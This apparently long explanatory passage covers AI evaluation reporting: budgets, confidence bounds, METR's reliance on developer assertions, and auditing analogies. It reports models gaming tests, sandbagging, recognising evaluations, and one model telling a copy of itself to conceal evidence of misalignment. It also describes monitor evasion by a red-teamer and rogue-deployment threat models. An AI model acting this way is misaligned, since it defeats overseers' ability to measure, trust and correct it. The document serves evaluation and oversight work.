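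The budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking task that models complete 80% of the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. For the most advanced models, that length rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the hardest ones first. UK AISI recommends reporting a curve of performance against budget instead of a single score.

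Extra budget raises scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared typical published budgets with much larger ones. Scores rose by an average of about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and by about the same on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, they rose by only 0.3 points. A score that barely rises with a larger budget is some evidence that the evaluator has found the limit, although a different harness might still raise it.

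In that study, McFadyen and colleagues let the models submit many answers and counted the best one. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most of the benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, because models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The best of many answers is a reasonable measure of what a model can do, but it is less useful to anyone in C's position, because a patient at an intake desk gets whichever answer the assistant happens to give.

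A report on dangerous capabilities should state the result with the limits of the test, as in "The model did not complete the attack in ten attempts of 100 million tokens each." Readers can then consider an attacker with a larger budget. A test can almost never establish that a model cannot carry out an attack. OpenAI also recommends giving the expected cost of a success. A 5% success rate may sound more reassuring than it should, since at $20 per attempt, an attacker who can recognise success should expect to pay about $400 for one.

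The lower bound holds only if the successes are genuine. A score can exceed the system's real ability if answers have leaked, or if an evaluator adjusts the prompts until the model does well on the scored questions. To prevent the second problem, the International Network recommends adjusting prompts on one set of questions and reporting results on another set that nobody has looked at during the adjustment.

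### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose C also wants to know whether the assistant ever reveals one patient's appointments to another. C runs 300 simulated conversations and finds no disclosures. "No disclosures in 300 conversations" is true, but the manager will probably take it to mean that disclosures never happen.

If the assistant discloses something in a fraction p of conversations, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no disclosures in 300 is (1 − p)^300. C can find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with its result by setting that chance to 5%:

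(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. A convenient approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials.

If all the hospitals that use C's assistant hold 50,000 conversations a day between them, an upper bound of one per cent allows for about 500 disclosures a day. The real number could well be zero, but C can't tell from this test. To bring the bound down to one disclosure a day, C would need about 150,000 clean trials, which is more than most evaluators could run or read.

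Even the 1% assumes that the trials are independent and that real use resembles the test. Trials often aren't independent. If C wrote 30 scripts and ran each one ten times with small changes, the runs of a script will probably succeed or fail together. In the worst case, C has only 30 independent trials and the bound rises to about 9.5%, or some 4,750 conversations a day. C's simulated patients also asked about their own appointments, so the bound doesn't cover an estranged husband who types in his wife's name and date of birth.

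The calculation also applies to zeros that other evaluators report. OpenAI's 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a test of whether models go beyond the targets they are authorised to work on. An earlier model did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in "0% of cases". That is plainly a large improvement, but how high the true rate could still be depends on the number of trials. Zero in 20 would leave room for a rate of 14%, and zero in 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%. An evaluator who reports a zero should always give the number of trials, and preferably the bound as well.

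### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11, 71 or more than 270 hours

In June 2026 the evaluation group METR tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and got three very different results from the same runs. METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

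GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
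|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

Each way of treating cheating measures something slightly different. Counting it as failure gives the length of task that the model completed within the rules. This may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if it had found no shortcut. Counting cheating as success mostly measures how well the model can satisfy the scoring software. Discarding the attempts would be fair only if the model cheated on a random selection of tasks, but doing so left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

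METR said that it did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. For that it used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. In the terms of a scope statement, METR checked the runs and relied on OpenAI for much of the evidence behind its conclusion. (It also published under an agreement that gave OpenAI a review of the post.)

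A fair sentence would be "METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11 hours with cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours with it counted as success, and METR considers neither estimate reliable." It would be too strong to write "METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11 hours", even though METR's standard method gave 11.3 hours. OpenAI's summary for the GPT-5.6 system card was also fair, because it quoted no figure and reported only that METR did not consider the result robust.

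Cheating had already changed an earlier result. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after people reviewed the successful runs and disqualified the ones that had exploited the test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since warned, in METR's November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

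### When the model suspects a test

A model can also lower its score deliberately, which evaluators call sandbagging. If it does this on tests of dangerous abilities, the evaluator will underestimate the danger. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found in 2025 that GPT-5 would sometimes sandbag to avoid having its capabilities removed.

Apollo, which specialises in testing models for deception, ran similar tests on a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo let the model learn that a high score might lead developers to remove its knowledge or block its release, which gave it a reason to score below 50%. The model answered 99.6% correctly on the main test. Taken alone, this is good evidence that the model doesn't sandbag.

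Apollo then read the model's written reasoning. In 52% of the samples where the model had an incentive to underperform, it showed moderate or stronger signs of suspecting that its alignment was being tested, and in some it wrote that the test was for sandbagging or deception. It showed such signs in 0% of the matching samples without that incentive. The accuracy score doesn't show whether the model answered honestly because it is honest or because it recognised the test.

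"GPT-5.5 does not sandbag" goes further than the test result supports. It is accurate to say "The version of GPT-5.5 that Apollo tested kept its accuracy when it had a reason to lower it, and showed signs of suspecting a test in about half of those samples." This wording leaves open whether the model kept its accuracy because it suspected a test.

A model that shows fewer signs of recognizing a test may not actually recognize tests less often. Apollo found such signs in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% from a version of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI notes that the newer model may be less aware or may just be less open about it. Rates from different reports are also hard to compare. OpenAI's earlier system card gives 22.1% for GPT-5.5 across Apollo's tests, about half the later figure, presumably because the tests or the scoring differed.

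It would be simpler if awareness always made models behave better, because evaluators could then treat every safety score as too generous. The evidence is more mixed:

- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. A correct description and an incorrect one moved the results substantially in opposite directions.
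- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated 7% of the time instead of 34%. The previous version hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and the author calls it tentative.
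- In Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), researchers describe cases where a model worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Here awareness inflated a capability score.

The first two results conflict less than they seem to. The line that changed Fable's behaviour told the model that the task was a benchmark and what it measured, and in Hsu and Arnesen's experiment the test's purpose was what mattered. It also matters whether the model guesses the purpose correctly. On one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about the purpose in about 70% of samples.

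How often a model recognises a test is therefore much less useful to know than how that recognition changes its behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes this complaint about the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts, awareness of a test appeared to shape some choice the model made, but gave little indication of whether it made those choices better or worse. An evaluator can get at least a rough answer by running the same items with and without cues that reveal the test, and reporting both scores. If the scores match, the result is more likely to carry over to real use. If they differ, the evaluator should say that behaviour in real use is uncertain.

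### One result at four strengths

C can now decide what to say about the 388 referrals. We assume that it drew the cases at random from the doctors' bank and had a nurse check the marking, but has not tested any non-urgent cases or run a pilot.

| Wording | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|
| "The assistant referred 388 of 400 simulated urgent cases, all in English, to a nurse." | Yes. C has the transcripts and has checked the marking. |
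| "We estimate that this version of the assistant refers about 97% of the urgent cases in our bank of 5,000 (95% confidence interval 95% to 98%), when patients write in English." | Yes, because C drew the cases at random. |
| "The assistant recognises medical emergencies." | No. An assistant that referred everybody would have scored higher. |
| "Patients with a medical emergency will be referred to a nurse." | No. C has not tested the assistant with real patients, and it missed 12 of the simulated ones. |

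C should use the sentence about the case bank and print the count of 388 beside it. C should also say that it has not measured how often the assistant refers patients who don't need a nurse.

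## What did the evaluator check, and what was it told?

C can vouch for the 388 referrals because it ran every conversation itself. An outside evaluator can run conversations too, but it usually can't see how the developer trained the model or what the developer's staff can get it to do. If the developer trained the model to hide some of its abilities, or keeps an in-house tool that doubles the model's performance, the evaluator's scores will be too low and the evaluator may never notice. So evaluators ask the developer about both, and have to make clear in their reports that the answers are not test results. METR's reports from 2025 and 2026 are the best-documented examples.

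### The assurance checklist

When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about the model. The answers, if true, would support METR's assumptions. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), they made METR more confident that its capability measurements and its monitoring of the model's reasoning were not misleading. Similarly, a doctor is more confident in a blood sugar result when the patient says he fasted, but she has only his word for it, and the result means something different if he ate.

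Readers of the GPT-5 report could not see exactly what OpenAI had promised. Sato, a METR staff member, listed the redactions in a comment on the LessWrong forum. They included details and specific language from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato added that none of this affected METR's conclusions. That may well be right, but the exact wording of an unverified assertion matters a good deal, because readers have only the wording to judge it by.

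### What if an assertion is false?

Three months later, METR included a summary of the assertions in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, another OpenAI model. METR concluded that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5 with respect to two dangers: AI speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold, and AI systems acquiring the resources to run independently and evading shutdown. It also concluded that OpenAI's next six months of development would pose low risk in these respects if trends held.

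METR did much of the checking itself. It ran the model on its suite of software tasks and estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. An automated monitor flagged 27 runs as possible cheating, and METR's staff reviewed them and disqualified 14. METR also examined 81 transcripts of the model's reasoning and found no sign of sandbagging. For the rest, it relied on assertions from OpenAI, which it said it had not independently verified and was assuming were true. It paired each group of assertions with the assumption they supported, so a reader can work out which assumption would lose support if an assertion were false.

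| OpenAI's assertion | What METR needed it for | What falls if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities | The tasks measure the model fairly | The time horizon as an estimate of ability, since it would be too low |
| There was no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | The written reasoning is worth reading | Most of the reassurance from the 81 transcripts |
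| The capabilities METR measured fit the trend in effective training compute (computing power, adjusted for better methods) | The model is no sudden leap, including in its ability to deceive evaluators | Part of the case that the model is an on-trend improvement |
| OpenAI knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's core results, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically | METR has not missed a much stronger set-up | The conclusion that the model is low-risk, since OpenAI could get more out of it than METR did |
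| OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight | The model had no easy chance to tamper with evidence | Confidence in whatever evidence OpenAI supplied, possibly including its other assertions |
| Confidential information about METR's forecast | The upper bound of 20 hours for the time horizon of models in the next six months | The forecast, though not the measurement of the present model |

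METR's conclusion depends on some of OpenAI's assertions more than others. The time horizon METR measured was already on the historical trend, so OpenAI's statement about training compute mostly supported what METR had found. The statement about elicitation techniques would be much harder to replace with METR's own tests. METR tried OpenAI's Codex harness, which seemed to do worse than METR's, but an evaluator can't rule out a private tool by testing the tools it has.

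The word "direct" narrows the assertion about hidden reasoning. A developer could truthfully say that it never penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning, even if other parts of the training taught the model, as a side effect, to write more innocently. Regardless of what OpenAI did, a monitor reading the transcripts can also miss sandbagging. When METR tried the same kind of monitor on artificial examples of sandbagging, the monitor caught 79% of them.

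The last row is the least useful to readers. METR's worst-case projection was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR expected most ways of calculating this to give less than 20 hours. One input was how long OpenAI might have been using equally capable models internally before releasing one. Before OpenAI had told it anything, METR assumed 60 days. It later received confidential information that made it more confident in the 20-hour bound, but readers aren't told what that information showed.

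METR also published a timeline, which is useful and takes little effort to disclose. It sent the checklist on 5 November 2025 and received answers to the most critical parts on 10 November. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected the checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. METR had four days, most of them busy, between receiving the answers and sending the report, so it had little time for follow-up questions.

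Follow-up questions can matter even when the developer is honest, because the people who answer a questionnaire may believe something that another team knows to be wrong. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. METR asked for assurances like the ones OpenAI had given, then questioned Anthropic's employees in writing and in interviews. METR later said that these exchanges had helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about how its training might make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. METR also acknowledged that its practices would not hold up against a developer who set out to game the review.

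### One questionnaire, four companies

In May 2026 METR extended the method from single models to whole companies. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models produce before answering. The companies also supplied non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against efforts to find it and shut it down.

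That conclusion rests on both kinds of evidence, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes it possible to separate them for one important step. Companies can monitor their agents by reading the reasoning that the models write. This works only if the models need to write their reasoning down and don't dress it up. METR tested the first condition by measuring performance without written reasoning on four benchmarks, and it ran experiments on how misleading the reasoning can be. It also relied on two things that it could not test in the same way:

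- Information about the models' architecture, which METR took to mean that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. If this information was wrong, an agent could plan a rogue deployment and leave the monitors nothing to read.
- The companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. If these were false, the monitors would still have text to read, but a harmless-looking text would be weaker evidence of a harmless plan.

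In either case, METR would have less reason to say that monitoring the reasoning was likely to work. Its main conclusion would be weaker but would still have some support, because METR had also found that agents performed much worse on challenges requiring stealth and strategic judgment, and it had run many of those challenges itself.

METR knew more about the monitors at Anthropic than at the other companies. A METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. For the other companies, METR relied largely on what they told it. METR's *Updates* list a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, published in October 2026, which found several new vulnerabilities. In May, therefore, METR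 had come closer to checking the claim that "the monitors work as described" at Anthropic than at OpenAI, although the same report covers both companies.

Answers to a questionnaire also go out of date. For METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI updated its answers on the questionnaire's key claims. It also told METR about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found this reassuring in one respect, since a company that catches and reports overt misbehaviour would probably catch something worse. That inference depends on OpenAI having shared a fair picture of its incidents. METR added that it might worry more about a future model with fewer visible faults, because such a model could have learned to evade detection, and that an ordinary pre-release test cannot settle the matter.

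### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the evidence

METR also reviews risk reports that developers write about their own models. This is closer to an attestation engagement than to a direct one, since the developer makes the case. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* gives separate verdicts on whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly (adequacy of information), whether the reasoning supports the claim (analytical rigour), and whether METR believes the claim, using evidence from any source (agreement).

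| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, fully automating R&D in key domains | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
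| The same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Yes |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident about the model's limits, its reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not applicable | Yes |

The last column of the third row could easily mislead if read alone. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but judged that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show this.

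Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy no longer distinguished between strong models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%. Even if all 16 had chosen that answer, it would be a poor basis for calling a catastrophe very unlikely.

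METR had other complaints about the survey. Staff could see from its title and opening lines that Anthropic would use it to rule a risk threshold in or out, and the questions in the key table were about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic contacted only the five people whose first answers implied a higher risk, to clarify what they had meant. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, but corrections collected this way can only move the result toward lower risk. Based on its earlier trials with software developers, METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work.

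Even a better survey would have left gaps in the argument. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, assuming that dangerous automation would show up there first. METR thought this was likely but wanted an explicit argument, and said it lacked the expertise in areas such as cybersecurity to investigate deeply. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing everyone. If AI systems ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction, the dangers that worried Anthropic could still arise.

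METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence outside Anthropic's report. It had its own evaluation results, and the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it substantially automating a risky field of science. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of internal use, which helped but were not decisive. Without the outside evidence, METR would have asked for much more information and might have classed some of the faults as critical. Some of that evidence did not exist when Anthropic wrote its report, so METR's agreement in May does not mean that the report had adequately supported its conclusion in February.

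"METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk was very low" is therefore true but leaves out the more useful finding. "METR confirmed Anthropic's risk assessment" is misleading, since most people would take it to mean that METR found Anthropic's evidence adequate. A fair summary would be "METR agrees that the risk was very low, but relies mainly on other evidence and considers Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it".

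The review also has two versions, which differ in how they treat one claim in Anthropic's report. Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five people it contacted had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was fifteen answers of "below 50%" and one unknown. The original review counted this as a significant issue with the adequacy of information. The updated review, which the table above follows, dropped the issue because METR expected Anthropic to correct the text. "Sufficient" in that version therefore describes a report that Anthropic had not yet published. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original, and promised a further review if the published changes differed in ways that affected its opinions.

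METR states that its review covers Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. It did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons, or whether Anthropic was right to leave certain internal evidence out of the public report. It also disclosed that it had reused material from an earlier engagement, including answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had redacted from a different report, on sabotage by the model. In its March review of the sabotage report, METR (2026) had also agreed that the risk was very low, though not negligible, but warned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment.

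### Confidentiality, vetoes, redactions and silent exits

A scope statement should also cover what the developer could remove from the report. If the developer could have stopped the evaluator from publishing bad news, the absence of bad news in the report is weaker evidence than it looks. METR has worked under several kinds of agreement and usually describes the terms near the top of the report.

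METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text. METR reported an informal understanding that they would look only for confidential information, and said it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review. It also said that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. Both facts belong in a report, because readers need to know how the review was handled this time and what a less cooperative company could do with the same legal right.

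A veto can block a whole report, so readers see only the reviews that companies allowed. Anthropic held a general veto over the May review of its R&D section, but it let METR say publicly throughout that the review was under way. If Anthropic had used the veto, outsiders would at least have noticed that the review never appeared. An evaluator who has to accept a veto should ask for the same permission, which wouldn't harm an honest developer.

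Anthropic also had a veto in October, over a review of the misalignment section of its August Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed the veto in a two-paragraph statement at the top of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, so readers learn how little the reviewers saw and how much the company could have altered. The reviewers wrote that they had based the "relatively lightweight" review solely on Anthropic's internal report, that Anthropic had redacted nothing, and that none of their conclusions had changed during Anthropic's review of the text.

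A developer that can redact a report but not veto it can still remove most of the evidence. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing parts. METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Anthropic said it redacted this evidence because it could help other developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

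METR had checked the redacted evidence, but its readers have to rely on METR's reading of it. This matters more than usual here because METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside experts who might have favoured a different one can't argue for it without seeing the evidence.

The terms were different for the Frontier Risk Report. The four companies had no right to approve the public report, and received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. But any company could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, before it approved the release of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company began the process and left. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR noted this only where it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. METR disclosed that it had sometimes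 left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and had tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The report therefore can't be used as a ranking, and a practice it doesn't mention isn't necessarily sound.

### Is this accountability?

Gyges (2026) thinks that disclosing such terms does not solve the problem. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that companies give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access employees have, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges replies that METR is not meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research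 centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside.

METR concedes much of this. In a note to the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, it wrote that readers should not interpret the evaluation as robust formal oversight or accountability. It argues that evaluators and companies can work out what to test and share more easily without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. METR also says that the Frontier pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, but that it stands by its conclusions. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies have given it model access and tokens. That only partly answers the objection about independence, because an evaluator can depend on access as much as on fees. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships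 influenced how it designed the pilot and how hard it pushed back on redactions.

The published record gives METR some support. While Anthropic held a veto, METR said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic might have preferred to keep both findings out of print, but both were published. But both reviews also agreed that the risk was low, so we can't tell from them what would happen to a review that found it high, which is the case where a regulator would need authority.

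Giving evaluators more access will not settle this. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. Such access lets evaluators check things they previously had to take on trust, but the company can still withdraw it. The November assessment also suggests a trade-off for readers, since METR saw a great deal inside Anthropic but could publish only a minority of the evidence that had persuaded it most.

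Even a fully independent auditor would have trouble verifying claims about the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Companies rarely make structured claims about this risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and there are no settled methods for measuring it. On this view, publishing the evidence matters more than finding a trusted party to review it privately, because many people will have to argue over what it means. For now, it is most reasonable to read a report like METR's as an expert opinion, published on terms that the company accepted. The tests that METR ran itself deserve more weight than the answers it received.

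### E's own statement

E is in a simpler position than METR was with OpenAI, because E could test A's open weights without asking A, as METR did with models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. E still can't see A's training data, though, and its conclusion depends on what was in it. So E put some questions to A in writing and added this paragraph to its report:

> We sent the 500 requests ourselves to the files listed in Annex 1, and two of our staff read every answer, so the count of 490 refusals is our own finding. We also rely on two statements that A gave us in writing on 12 March 2026, which we print in full in Annex 2 and have not verified. The first is that A's training data contained neither our requests nor close copies of them. If that is false, the count still stands, but it is no longer good evidence that the model refuses other direct requests of this kind. The second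 is that A knows of no simple rewording that gets around the refusals. If that is false, our conclusion holds only for wordings like those in our test set. A also sent us a summary of its own refusal tests, which we did not rely on. We did not examine A's training data or its training process. A did not pay us. Under a confidentiality agreement, A saw this report ten days before publication and could remove confidential information, but it could not block the report or change our conclusions. It removed one sentence about where it obtained its training data, and none of our conclusions depend on that sentence.

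## How do auditors in other fields report work they did not do themselves?

E's conclusion depends on two written statements from A. C's depends on B's letter, on E's report, and probably on a company that hosts its software. Financial auditors and the engineers who certify chips and car parts have dealt with chains like this for decades, but they haven't settled on one rule. Some name the other party and leave its work out, while others must answer for all the work, including work they never saw.

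### The supplier's supplier

Suppose a company pays another firm to run its payroll. The company's auditor needs to know whether the payroll firm's controls work. Controls are procedures that prevent or catch errors, such as a rule that two people must approve any change to a salary. To avoid separate visits from every customer's auditor, the payroll firm hires one auditor and gives the report to all its customers. In the United States this is called a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report. A SOC 1 report covers controls that affect customers' financial accounts. A SOC 2 report covers controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy, according to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*.

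The payroll firm may itself rent servers from a data centre. The accounting firm Schneider Downs describes two ways to handle such a supplier.

| | Inclusive method | Carve-out method |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the system | Includes the supplier's services and controls | Names the supplier's services and the types of control expected of it |
| Auditor's tests | Cover the supplier's controls as well as the payroll firm's | Exclude the supplier's controls, but cover how the payroll firm monitors them |
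| Supplier's part | Signs a written assertion and a representation letter, and lets the auditor in | None |
| When it suits | The supplier has no report of its own, agrees to take part, or does so much of the work that leaving it out would make the report less useful | The supplier has its own SOC report, or won't commit to taking part |

A payroll firm with several suppliers can include one and carve out another. The inclusive method gives readers more information, but the supplier has to cooperate. A small payroll firm would probably find it hard to persuade a large cloud company to admit the payroll firm's auditor.

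Even when a report carves out the data centre, the payroll firm has to explain what the data centre does for it, which controls it expects there, and how it monitors the data centre, for example by reading the data centre's own SOC report every year. The auditor then has to judge whether that monitoring is appropriate. So the auditor has checked the payroll firm's oversight of the data centre, even though nobody on the audit has visited the building.

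### Controls that somebody else has to run

The controls expected of a supplier are called complementary subservice organisation controls, and those expected of a customer are called complementary user entity controls. Even a payroll firm with a secure website can't stop a customer's former employee from logging in if the customer never cancels the account, so the firm lists "customers cancel the accounts of people who leave" as a control that its customers must run.

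Deloitte's *Reviewing third-party SOC reports*, a guide for companies that receive these reports, says that the auditor lists the customers' controls but does not test them. Without those controls, the payroll firm's own controls may not be enough to meet the stated objective. Deloitte recommends that customers list all these controls in a table, record which ones apply to them and why, and test the relevant ones periodically. It also warns that a customer may need further controls that the report does not suggest.

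Customers have similar work to do on carved-out suppliers, because the payroll firm's report alone does not show whether the data centre does what the payroll firm expects. If the data centre matters to them, they should get its SOC report too and use the list of expected controls to find the relevant parts. If it has no report, they should plan another procedure.

In a scope statement, the payroll firm's own controls would count as checked, and the assumed controls on both lists would count as relied on. Readers can use the lists to see what has to be true elsewhere and who has to make it true.

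### A date or a period

SOC reports also come in two types. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the company designed its controls suitably, as of a specified date. A Type 2 report covers a period, often six months or a year, and adds an opinion on whether the controls worked throughout it. The auditor also describes each test and its result. A Type 1 report may establish that the payroll firm has a sensible rule about two approvals, but only a Type 2 report gives evidence that staff followed it during the period.

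Even a Type 2 report leaves a gap, which Deloitte calls the bridge period, between the end of the period it covers and the day someone relies on it. Customers can ask for a bridge letter, in which the payroll firm indicates whether its controls have changed materially since the audit. The payroll firm writes this letter, not the auditor, so customers who rely on it are taking the firm's word for the most recent months. When the gap is long, Deloitte suggests further steps, such as closer monitoring or asking the auditor to do more work.

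Most AI evaluations, like a Type 1 report, cover a short time, although E ran its model instead of reading a design document. The hospital would learn more about C from something like a Type 2 report. An auditor could check six months of C's update records to see whether C reran its simulations before each new version went live.

SOC 2 reports are also restricted to the company and to readers who already know the system, how it interacts with suppliers and customers, and what the risks are. The profession assumes that other readers might misunderstand the reports. C, by contrast, put a one-line summary of E's report in a brochure for anyone to read.

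### Company groups: two opposite rules

A large company often owns subsidiaries that other accounting firms audit. The parent's auditor has to give an opinion on the accounts of the whole group, including figures it did not examine. The standards it follows determine whether it may tell readers about the other firm.

For companies listed in the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules. Its standard *AS 1206* lets the lead auditor divide responsibility with another firm. The lead auditor must then name that firm in its report and disclose how much of the group the firm audited, for example as a percentage of total assets. In the model wording, the lead auditor writes that it did not audit the subsidiary and that its opinion on the subsidiary's figures is "based solely on the report of Firm ABC". Under the earlier standard, *AS 1205*, readers were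 to treat naming the other firm as a sign of divided responsibility, not as a qualification of the opinion.

To divide responsibility with another firm, the lead auditor must tell that firm in writing that it plans to do so, get written confirmation that the firm is independent and licensed, and find out whether it is familiar with the relevant rules. If the other firm's opinion contains a reservation, the lead auditor must normally repeat it. The lead auditor must also make sure that somebody tests how the subsidiary's figures are combined with the parent's, since neither firm's separate audit would necessarily cover that. A lead auditor that can't meet these conditions must do the work itself, qualify or withhold its opinion, or withdraw.

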